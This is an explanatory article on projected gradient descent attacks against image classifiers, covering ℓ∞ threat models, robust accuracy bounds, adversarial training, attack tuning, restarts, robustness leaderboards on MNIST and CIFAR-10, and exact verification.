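# Projected gradient descent attacks and the leaderboards that rank adversarially trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10

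## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. The search takes many small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error, and after each step it brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original. Researchers use PGD to attack image classifiers, to train classifiers that withstand attack, and to measure how well the training worked. Public tables rank models by this last measurement, which is a percentage. The search can miss misclassifications that exist, so the reliability of a model's rank depends on how well the search finds them.

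Much of this work uses two collections of small images. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Its test set also holds 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, so each test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on either data set. A network receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072.

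### Adversarial examples and the threat model

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Images made to fool one network also tended to fool others with different layers or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", meaning that someone chooses them to damage a particular network's predictions as much as possible.

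Before anyone can count such errors, "small" needs a definition. A threat model supplies one, by laying down what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The commonest is the ℓ∞ (read "ell-infinity") model, in which the attacker may change all the pixels independently but may change none of them by more than a perturbation budget ε. The permitted versions of an image x form the set

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } i\,\}$$

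Researchers call this set a ball, though it is a cube with 784 dimensions for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. In practice, the changed image's pixel values must also stay within the valid range.

The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3, on a scale where 0 is blank background and 1 is full ink. For CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, or 8 steps on the standard 256-level scale, which is about 3% of the range. (Some papers round this to 0.031, which makes the test very slightly easier.) These limits are meant to rule out changes that alter what the picture really shows. A sensible budget must be below 0.5, because an attacker who can change each pixel by that much can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can identify.

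The MNIST budget can be nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one because the digits are almost pure black and white, with intermediate greys produced by resizing the original scans. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can raise a background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and lower an ink pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7, so a network that applies a threshold between those values undoes much of the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD the standard attack, reports that the first layer of its robust MNIST network had learned to threshold pixels. This defence does not carry over to natural colour images.

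The standard assumption is a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how its error changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must use another method, such as building adversarial images on a substitute network and hoping they also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 50.0% of test images under a seven-step white-box PGD attack, and 64.2% when the same attack was run on an independently trained copy and the resulting images were transferred to the original.

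### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model f classifies correctly everywhere in the ball around them. For N test images with labels y,

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\;\#\{\,i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)\,\}$$

The ball includes the unperturbed image, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images. Robust accuracy also does not depend on what the attacker knows. An image counts as an error if any image in its ball is misclassified, even if no attacker could have found the misclassified one. White-box access matters only because it improves the search.

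R is hard to compute because the network must classify an image correctly for every permitted perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and in practice exact methods fail on large models. Researchers can instead run attacks, which take little computation. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 45.8%. This left 5,420 permitted images that the network misclassified, and anyone can check those by running the network on them. Some of the other 4,580 test images may have no adversarial example within the budget, and others may have one that the attack missed. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

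Every robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. A poor choice of step size or too few steps makes a network look more robust than it is. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, warn that such a figure "may give a false sense of security". If two attacks break different images, the tester can tighten the bound by counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds.

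A proof works from the other side. If a verification program establishes that no point in the ball changes the prediction, that image is certainly robust, and the share of images with such proofs is a lower bound on R. An image without a proof may still be robust, since most verifiers approximate the network and may fail on an image that has no adversarial example at all. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, set out the resulting bracket:

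$$\text{share proved robust} \;\le\; R \;\le\; 1 - \text{share broken by attack}$$

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy depends on the model. For one MNIST network in their paper, the upper bound was 48%. One verifier could certify 14% of the images, a second 22%, and the two together 36%, which leaves 12% undecided. The gap is much narrower for a small five-layer CIFAR-10 network whose designers trained it with verification in mind. Proofs cover 32.24% of the images, and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack, a difference of about 40 images. That precision came with low accuracy on unaltered images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly. For most of the models that researchers want to compare, lower bounds are far too loose to be useful, and Croce and colleagues chose to rank by upper bounds alone.

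### The min-max objective and adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss L small, where the loss is a smooth measure of error on an image x with label y. The commonest choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. Mądry and colleagues changed the objective to let an attacker act first:

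$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big)$$

Here D is the distribution the images come from and S is the set of permitted perturbations δ. The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the permitted perturbation of a given image that makes the loss as large as possible while the weights are fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization, finding weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

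If the maximum cross-entropy loss in the ball around an image is below log 2, the network gives the right class a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no permitted change can fool it. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but a deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of its input, and no known fast method is sure to find the highest.

Adversarial training approximately solves the min-max problem. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs an attack against the current network, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, keeps the labels, and takes an ordinary training step. The paper's experiments used PGD from a random starting point, with 40 steps per image on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem gives this method some theoretical support. It says that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient computed at an inner maximiser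 gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common network components have points where no derivative exists and PGD returns only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

They also had evidence that PGD approximated the inner maximum well. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images per data set, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They acknowledged that much higher isolated peaks could still exist, but the results suggested that these would be hard to find with gradient-based attacks.

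A comparison in the same paper shows that the quality of the inner search matters a great deal. The researchers trained three copies of one wide CIFAR-10 architecture: one on ordinary images, one on images from PGD, and one on images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step of full size ε. They then tested each network with both attacks.

| Training images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
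|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the FGSM-trained network scores higher under the one-step attack than with no attack, which is impossible for a true robust accuracy. FGSM produces a narrow range of perturbations, and the network had learned to recognise them. Under PGD, it gets nothing right. The PGD-trained network still scores 45.8% under this stronger attack, but the table doesn't show whether that is close to its true robust accuracy.

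Robustness of this kind lowers clean accuracy, here by 7.9 points, which is about typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.59 points. Adversarial training also needs large networks. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

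### Attack leaderboards and defence leaderboards

Two kinds of public table have grown up around these measurements, and they answer different questions.

An attack leaderboard fixes one model and ranks attacks by how far they lower its accuracy. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, released the training code and architecture of a robust MNIST network, kept its weights secret for some months, and invited anyone to submit perturbed test images. After publishing the weights, they opened a second table for white-box attacks. A companion page, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), did the same for CIFAR-10. Each accuracy in a white-box table is an upper bound on the model's unknown robust accuracy, so the lowest is the best estimate available, which is 88.00% for the MNIST network. A weak attack ranks near the bottom and does not affect this estimate. The format's weakness is that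 it covers only one model. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had already overfitted to the few models on which everyone tried them.

A defence leaderboard fixes an attack and ranks models by their accuracy under it. The best known is RobustBench, whose standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel counted 98 robust models on RobustBench, with a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. For reference, the leaderboard also lists an ordinary network in last place, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

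Each figure in this table is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so the table may rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose the attack overstates the robust accuracy of model A by a gap g(A) and that of model B by g(B). A's measured lead over B reflects a real lead only if it is larger than g(A) − g(B). If the gaps are equal, the order is right even though both figures are too high. If the attack is unusually weak against one model, that model can rank too high, and readers cannot tell this from the published percentage. For example, a table based on FGSM would rank the FGSM-trained network above the PGD-trained one, by 95.1% to 56.1%, but PGD reverses the order.

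AutoAttack is a far better test than FGSM, but it can also overestimate robustness, and RobustBench keeps a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. For most models, the two columns are identical or nearly identical. A network built on k-Winners-Take-All, a design that passes on only the largest outputs of each layer, has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. Running two of AutoAttack's component attacks for longer, one of them with 30 restarts, reduces this to 7.40%, so 60% of the images that the standard test had counted as robust were not.

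## How a PGD attack runs and how its settings are chosen

Before running PGD, a tester must choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss to maximize. These choices determine how much the measured robust accuracy exceeds the true one.

### The algorithm

For one image x with label y, and pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack runs as follows:

```
Given: model f, budget ε, K steps of size α, R restarts, surrogate loss L

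if f misclassifies x: count the image as broken and stop
repeat R times:
    x' = x + random noise, uniform between -ε and ε for each pixel
    x' = clip x' to [0, 1]
    repeat K times:
        g  = gradient of L(f(x'), y) with respect to the pixels of x'
        x' = x' + α · sign(g)            # sign step
        x' = clip x' to [x - ε, x + ε]   # projection onto the ε-ball
        x' = clip x' to [0, 1]           # valid pixel values
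        if f misclassifies x': count the image as broken and stop
count the image as correctly classified under attack
```

The random noise starts each run at a different point in the ball. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends random starts partly as a precaution against gradient masking. A model with gradient masking has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help an attacker find them.

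The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation computes all 3,072 of these rates for a CIFAR-10 image at once. Ordinary training uses the same procedure to adjust the model's weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

The sign step discards the size of each of these values and keeps only its direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α. If the loss were linear near x', no other move that changes each pixel by at most α would raise it more. Mądry and colleagues gave a practical reason for using signs, which is that they make the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients can be minute where a network is very confident, and a step proportional to them would hardly move the image. (Since the attack raises the loss, it is really gradient ascent. The name comes from treating it as descent on the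 negative loss.)

Projection moves the image to the nearest permitted point. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel separately. If a pixel started at 0.5, the budget is 0.3 and a step moves the pixel to 0.85, projection returns it to 0.8. A final clip to the valid pixel range keeps the result a valid image.

Published code differs in when it checks for success. *pgd_attack.py*, a script for the MNIST challenge, and Torchattacks, a widely used Python library, both take all K steps and save only the last point. If a run passes through a misclassified point and then leaves it, these programs miss the error. The pseudocode that Gowal and colleagues published checks after every step. This adds almost no computation, because the network already has to run on each point to compute the next gradient, and only the final point needs an extra run.

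### FGSM and the basic iterative method

PGD grew out of two simpler attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of full size from the original image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at x. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by the sum of g_i δ_i over all pixels, where g is the gradient. Each term is largest when δ_i is ε with the same sign as g_i, so the greatest possible increase is

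$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

This sum grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the formula is exact and FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits that FGSM had perturbed with a budget of 0.25.

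In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the direction that looks best at x may be wrong once the image has moved by ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is meant to be fast and should not be expected to produce optimal perturbations.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which replaces FGSM's single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. The method starts from the original image and clips every intermediate result to the ball and to the valid pixel range. On ImageNet photographs, it produced better adversarial images than FGSM at budgets below 48/255.

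The basic iterative method differs from a single run of PGD only in its starting point. The software library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the method as PGD with the random start switched off. Likewise, PGD in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) has the same parameters as the iterative method, plus a switch for an initial random perturbation. Without the random start, the attack is deterministic, so restarting it would only repeat the same run.

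### The loss that the search increases

The attacker wants the network to misclassify an input, but a classification is either right or wrong, so it provides no useful gradient for the search. PGD therefore tries to maximize a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the network approaches an error. The two usual losses depend on the logits z₁, …, z_C, the scores the network computes for its C classes before converting them to probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

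$$L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = -z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, so it is negative when the network is correct and positive when the network is wrong. Cross-entropy has no threshold that separates correct answers from wrong ones. For example, if a network gives the right class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, its answer is correct and its cross-entropy is 0.92. If it gives the right class 0.48 and a single wrong class 0.52, its answer is wrong, but its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.73.

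A program that combines several restarts by comparing their losses can discard a successful attack. *multi_restart_pgd_attack.py*, a script for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, keeps the point with the highest cross-entropy for each image and then counts how many of the kept points the network classifies correctly. If one run finds a misclassified point with loss 0.73 and a later run ends at a correctly classified point with loss 0.92, the script keeps the second point and counts the image as correctly classified. A program avoids this problem if it records a success as soon as any run finds a misclassified point.

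With only two classes, the choice between the losses makes no difference to a sign step. Cross-entropy then equals log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin loss, so the two rise and fall together and their gradients have the same signs. With ten classes they can disagree. If p_i is the probability that the network assigns to class i, the gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla z_i - \nabla z_y) \qquad\qquad \nabla L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla z_j - \nabla z_y$$

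where j is the strongest wrong class. Cross-entropy pushes towards all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss pushes towards the leading one alone. Gowal and colleagues found that the two perform about equally on most models, with a slight advantage for the margin loss on some.

Papers often call the margin loss the CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, but programs that use this name can compute different losses. *pgd_attack.py* stops increasing its CW loss once the wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's by 50, and *multi_restart_pgd_attack.py* stops once the two are equal. The MNIST script also sets the right class's logit to zero before looking for the largest wrong one. If all the wrong logits are negative, the script selects that zero, and the gradient then pushes the right class down without pushing any wrong class up. The CIFAR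 script avoids this error by subtracting 10,000 from the right class's entry.

### A worked example

Take an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier that is correct as long as the right class's lead

$$m = 0.5 + x_1 - x_2$$

is above zero. The margin loss is −m. The original image is (0.5, 0.5), where m = 0.5, and the budget is 0.3, so each pixel may range from 0.2 to 0.8. The gradient of −m is (−1, 1) everywhere. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces m by 0.2 until a pixel reaches its limit.

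| Step | Start at the image | m | Start at (0.7, 0.4) | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.1 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.2 |
| 4 | | | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.0 |
| 5 | | | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.1 |

The attack succeeds at step 3 when it starts from the image. From (0.7, 0.4), a possible random start, it needs five steps. Step 4 produces an exact tie, which doesn't count as an error. Step 5 would take x₂ to 0.9, but the projection returns it to 0.8. FGSM succeeds in a single step of 0.3 from the image because this classifier is linear.

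The misclassified points fill a small triangle in one corner of the permitted square, about 1.4% of the square's area. Random perturbations would need about 72 attempts on average to hit the triangle, whereas PGD always reaches it if it can move far enough. A tester who allowed only three steps from (0.7, 0.4) would have stopped at m = 0.2 and counted the image as robust.

### How far the attack can travel

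K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα, so an attack that starts from the original image needs Kα to be at least ε to reach the edge of the ball. If Kα equals ε, the attack reaches the edge only if the gradient keeps the same sign at every step, so in practice Kα should be larger. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives ten steps for ε = 8. They chose this number to let the attack reach the edge without too much computation.

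A random start can put a pixel on the wrong side of the ball. In the worked example, the worst start is (0.8, 0.2), from which both pixels must move by 0.6, twice the budget, and the attack takes six steps. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks over a range of budgets, they ran 100 steps and set the step size by the rule

$$\alpha = \frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{100}$$

The total travel is 2.5ε. Crossing the ball takes at most 2ε per pixel from any starting point, which leaves at least 0.5ε for moving along the boundary. In the worked example, five steps with the same total travel would each have size 0.15, and the attack would succeed from every start within four steps.

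Mądry and colleagues did not follow this rule in their main experiments. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, which is less than twice the budget of 0.3. This matters little, because clipping to valid values leaves nearly black or white MNIST pixels a range only about 0.3 wide. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale. These steps can move a pixel 14 levels, and the allowed range for a mid-range pixel is 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge can get within 2 levels of the other. They tested with 20 steps of the same size and reported that other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly.

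The total distance an attack can move, which is the number of steps times the step size, still varies widely. By default, Torchattacks takes ten steps of 2/255, which matches the 2.5ε total, but the usage example in the same file uses steps of 1/255 and so covers half the distance. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a test with 20 steps of ε/4, for a total of 5ε, and three random restarts. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which studies classifiers of financial images, starts the attack from the original image and takes ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel can reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step moves it in the same direction.

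In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained classifiers on census records with a nominal budget of 0.3 in standardised units. Their training attack started from the original record and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could not move any value by more than 0.10, and the projection was never needed. They pointed this out and did not treat the training attack as a solution of the inner maximization at 0.3. Their test attack used a random start and steps of ε/5. In the worked example, an attack with the training settings would end at (0.4, 0.6) with m = 0.3 and miss the error.

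| Attack | Budget ε | Steps | Start | Total travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 8/255 | 10 of 1/255 | original | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | random | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 | random | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | 8/255 | 20 of 2/255 | random | 5ε |
| Torchattacks, default | 8/255 | 10 of 2/255 | random | 2.5ε |
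| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.1 and 0.2 | 20 of ε/4 | random | 5ε |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* | various | 10 of ε/10 | original | ε |
| Rivas and Frank, training | 0.3 | 10 of 0.01 | original | 0.33ε |
| Rivas and Frank, testing | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 of ε/5 | random | 2ε |

Steps that cover enough total distance can still be too large to search well. If α is 2ε or more, every sign step moves each pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the attack only tries corners of the cube. This is harmless for a linear classifier, whose worst point is always a corner, but a deep network may make its errors elsewhere in the cube. Even with smaller steps, a pixel keeps jumping back and forth across its best value if that value lies between two points it can reach.

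A common remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them. Gowal and colleagues usually begin with a step size of 0.1 and divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 is more than three times the budget, so the early steps can cross the whole ball and the late ones make fine adjustments. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) instead drew the step size at random and obtained better results than classical PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no extra computation. AutoAttack's versions of PGD adjust the step size automatically.

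### Restarts and the cost of an attack

A run that climbs to a poor local maximum stays there, and more steps may not help. Another starting point might. If a single run breaks a particular image with probability p, then R independent runs break it with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^R$$

If each run has a 5% chance of breaking an image, 20 restarts break it 64% of the time and 50 restarts 92%. Restarts don't help on images where every run succeeds or no run can. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that using at least ten random starting points has worked well in earlier research.

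Training needs only one PGD run per image on each pass through the data. Mądry and colleagues explained that the trainer makes many passes and picks a new random start for each image every time, so restarts within a batch bring no benefit. A poor perturbation in one pass does little harm, since the next pass offers another chance. In a test, each image gets only as many runs as the tester chooses, and it counts towards the model's robust accuracy if they all fail.

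Cost is the other reason to keep training attacks short. Each PGD step takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. For N images,

$$\text{cost} = N \times R \times K \times (\text{one forward pass} + \text{one backward pass})$$

With seven attack steps per image, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes eight forward-backward passes for every one in ordinary training. With the 40 steps used on MNIST, it takes 41. A tester runs the attack only once per model, so the test can use far more computation per image. A 20-step test with one restart needs at most 200,000 forward-backward passes for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In one MNIST test, Gowal and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or up to 1.8 million forward-backward passes for a single image.

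The attack takes less computation if the program stops working on an image once it finds a perturbed version that the model misclassifies. If the first run succeeds on more than half of the test set, the second run takes less than half as much computation. The remaining images take up most of the computation and determine the final robust accuracy.

A fair comparison of different attacks has to count forward and backward passes, because the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end of each restart.

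### The order in which to tune

Most settings can be changed in one direction without weakening the attack. An extra restart can only break more images, provided that the program keeps every success, and extra steps of the same size can only extend the search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore advises testers to pick the stronger setting when in doubt. Step size is an exception, because an attack can fail with steps that are too small or too large. If a formula such as 2.5ε/K ties the step size to the number of steps K, changing the number of steps also changes their size. A longer attack then follows a different path and may miss an image that the shorter one broke.

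Gowal and colleagues advise testers to tune the optimiser, the surrogate loss and the step size with a single restart, then use the remaining computation for more restarts. A trial with one restart takes little computation, so the tester can compare many combinations, and using the best one makes each later restart more likely to succeed. Gowal and colleagues would increase both steps and restarts if computation were unlimited, but they found no clear rule for dividing a limited amount between the two.

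The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. The most common rule uses only the gradient's sign, but Gowal and colleagues usually start with Adam, a method from network training that scales each pixel's step using running averages of its past gradients. They combine it with the margin loss and the shrinking step size described above. Adam gave them the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. Sign steps were more efficient on some networks, such as those with sigmoid activations, whose outputs level off for large inputs. The common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a constant step of about ε/10 often gave reasonable results, but in a year of tests they could always improve on it. They warned that their starting values need tuning for each model.

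*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) followed a similar order, but its first stage took somewhat more computation. It compared step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 over several step counts, always with five restarts. It then held the attack at 40 steps of 0.01 and varied the number of restarts. For other perturbation budgets, it tuned the step size again.

A tester can also combine several step sizes instead of choosing one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) pools runs with steps of ε/4 and ε/10, usually with five restarts for each, and adds the result of a one-step attack. This doubles the computation in a PGD test, but the tester no longer has to know in advance which step size suits the model. The larger step is essential in the shortest of these tests, which has five steps. Five steps of ε/10 cover half the budget, while five steps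 of ε/4 cover 1.25 times the budget, which is still too little to cross the ball if the attack starts on the wrong side.

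## What mathematics and exact verification show about the errors PGD misses

Extra restarts lower the measured robust accuracy of some models more than others, so they can change a ranking. Attacks alone can't show how far a model's measured robust accuracy is above its true robust accuracy, but exact verification can for some networks, because it determines whether an image has any adversarial example.

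### How restarts can reverse a ranking

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a PGD run succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, which is the set of points from which the search climbs to that example. With a random start, the probability p that one run breaks an image is therefore the fraction of the permitted set covered by these basins.

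By the restart formula, r runs all miss the image with probability (1 − p)^r. For N test images with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, the robust accuracy that a tester should expect to measure is

$$A_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_i)^r$$

Only images with p strictly between 0 and 1 make the result depend on r.

Suppose 80% of the test images are safe for model A, every PGD run breaks the same 10%, and a single run breaks each of the remaining 10% with probability 0.05. For model B, 85% are safe and every run breaks the other 15%. B's true robustness is higher, at 85% compared with 80% for A.

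| Runs per image | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 85.0% | A |
| 5 | 87.7% | 85.0% | A |
| 13 | 85.1% | 85.0% | A |
| 14 | 84.9% | 85.0% | B |
| 20 | 83.6% | 85.0% | B |
| 50 | 80.8% | 85.0% | B |

The order changes at 14 runs, when 0.95^r first falls below one half. These are expected values, and with 10,000 test images A's figure varies by chance by about 0.16 points at that stage, so either model could come out ahead in a real test at 13 or 14 runs.

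Adding restarts until the accuracy stops falling, as testers often do, is a weak safeguard. If p were 0.001 for A's difficult images, going from one run to 50 would lower A's accuracy only from 90.0% to 89.5%. The curve would look almost flat while A was still 4.5 points ahead of B, and B would not overtake A until run 693.

### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

A low p does not require a complicated network. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input value, three classes and a linear classifier. The right class is 0, and the attacker may move the input by up to ε in either direction. Let t be the change as a fraction of ε, so that t runs from −1 to 1, and suppose that the two wrong classes trail the right one by these amounts:

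$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\,t \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.2\,t$$

Class 1's score minus the correct class's score rises as the input moves right but reaches only −0.2 at the edge, so the model never predicts class 1. The same difference for class 2 rises as the input moves left and reaches +0.2, where the model misclassifies the input. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at t = 0. A run that starts on the left finds the error, but one that starts on the right climbs to the right edge and stops at a correctly classified point. Each run succeeds half the time, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

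In a harder version of the example, the slope that leads to the error covers only a small part of the interval, and at least one of two runs finds the error 25% of the time. The chance p that a single run finds it is therefore about 13%, and it would take 21 runs to reach a 95% chance of success.

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, which they call MultiTargeted, is to give each restart a single wrong class t and maximize z_t − z_y, where y is the right class. In the example, the run aimed at class 2 moves left from any starting point and always succeeds. They prove that for a linear classifier with C classes and a convex set of permitted inputs, C − 1 such runs always find an optimal attack. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the ℓ∞ ball does.)

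The proof is short. For a linear classifier, z_t − z_y is a linear function of the pixels, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum that falls short of the global one. Gradient ascent therefore reaches the top from anywhere, given enough steps. If w_t and w_y are the weights of the two classes, and one ignores the limits on valid pixel values, the top is

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} (z_t - z_y)(x') = (z_t - z_y)(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_{t,i} - w_{y,i}|$$

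The image has an adversarial example exactly when at least one of these C − 1 maxima is positive. The margin loss takes the largest of the differences before the search begins, which produces a convex function such as the V above. Convex functions are easy to minimize, but a search that tries to maximize one can stop at a local maximum below the global one. Cross-entropy is also convex for a linear classifier and has the same problem.

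Gowal and colleagues tested PGD on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. With more classes, PGD also did worse as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. Good classifiers have few reachable wrong classes, so in this setting PGD overestimates the robustness of good models more than that of bad ones.

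The theorem also covers a network that is linear throughout the ball around an image, even if it is nonlinear elsewhere, but deep networks generally aren't linear within the ball. Their hidden layers can map the ball to a non-convex set of logits, and z_t − z_y can then have several local maxima. A run aimed at the correct target may therefore still stop at a poor local maximum. Gowal and colleagues constructed two-dimensional examples with a non-convex permitted set in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed than the class-by-class attack, and slightly shifting the input reverses the result.

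How well the theorem holds in practice depends on how close the network is to linear. Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around test images. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients pointed in only a few directions, which suggests that these networks are nearly linear. The class-by-class attack beat ordinary PGD on them with the same amount of computation. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was much less linear, and ordinary PGD did slightly better on it. The number of restarts seemed to matter more than the loss for that network.

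### How hard exact verification is

PGD cannot show that an image has no adversarial example, whatever loss or number of restarts it uses. That takes a proof covering the whole ball, which is hard in general. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, x), and proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. One such question is whether any image in the ball scores higher for class 3 than for class 8.

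The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the problem 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds, where a clause such as "a or b or not c" joins three terms. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes whether a clause holds:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

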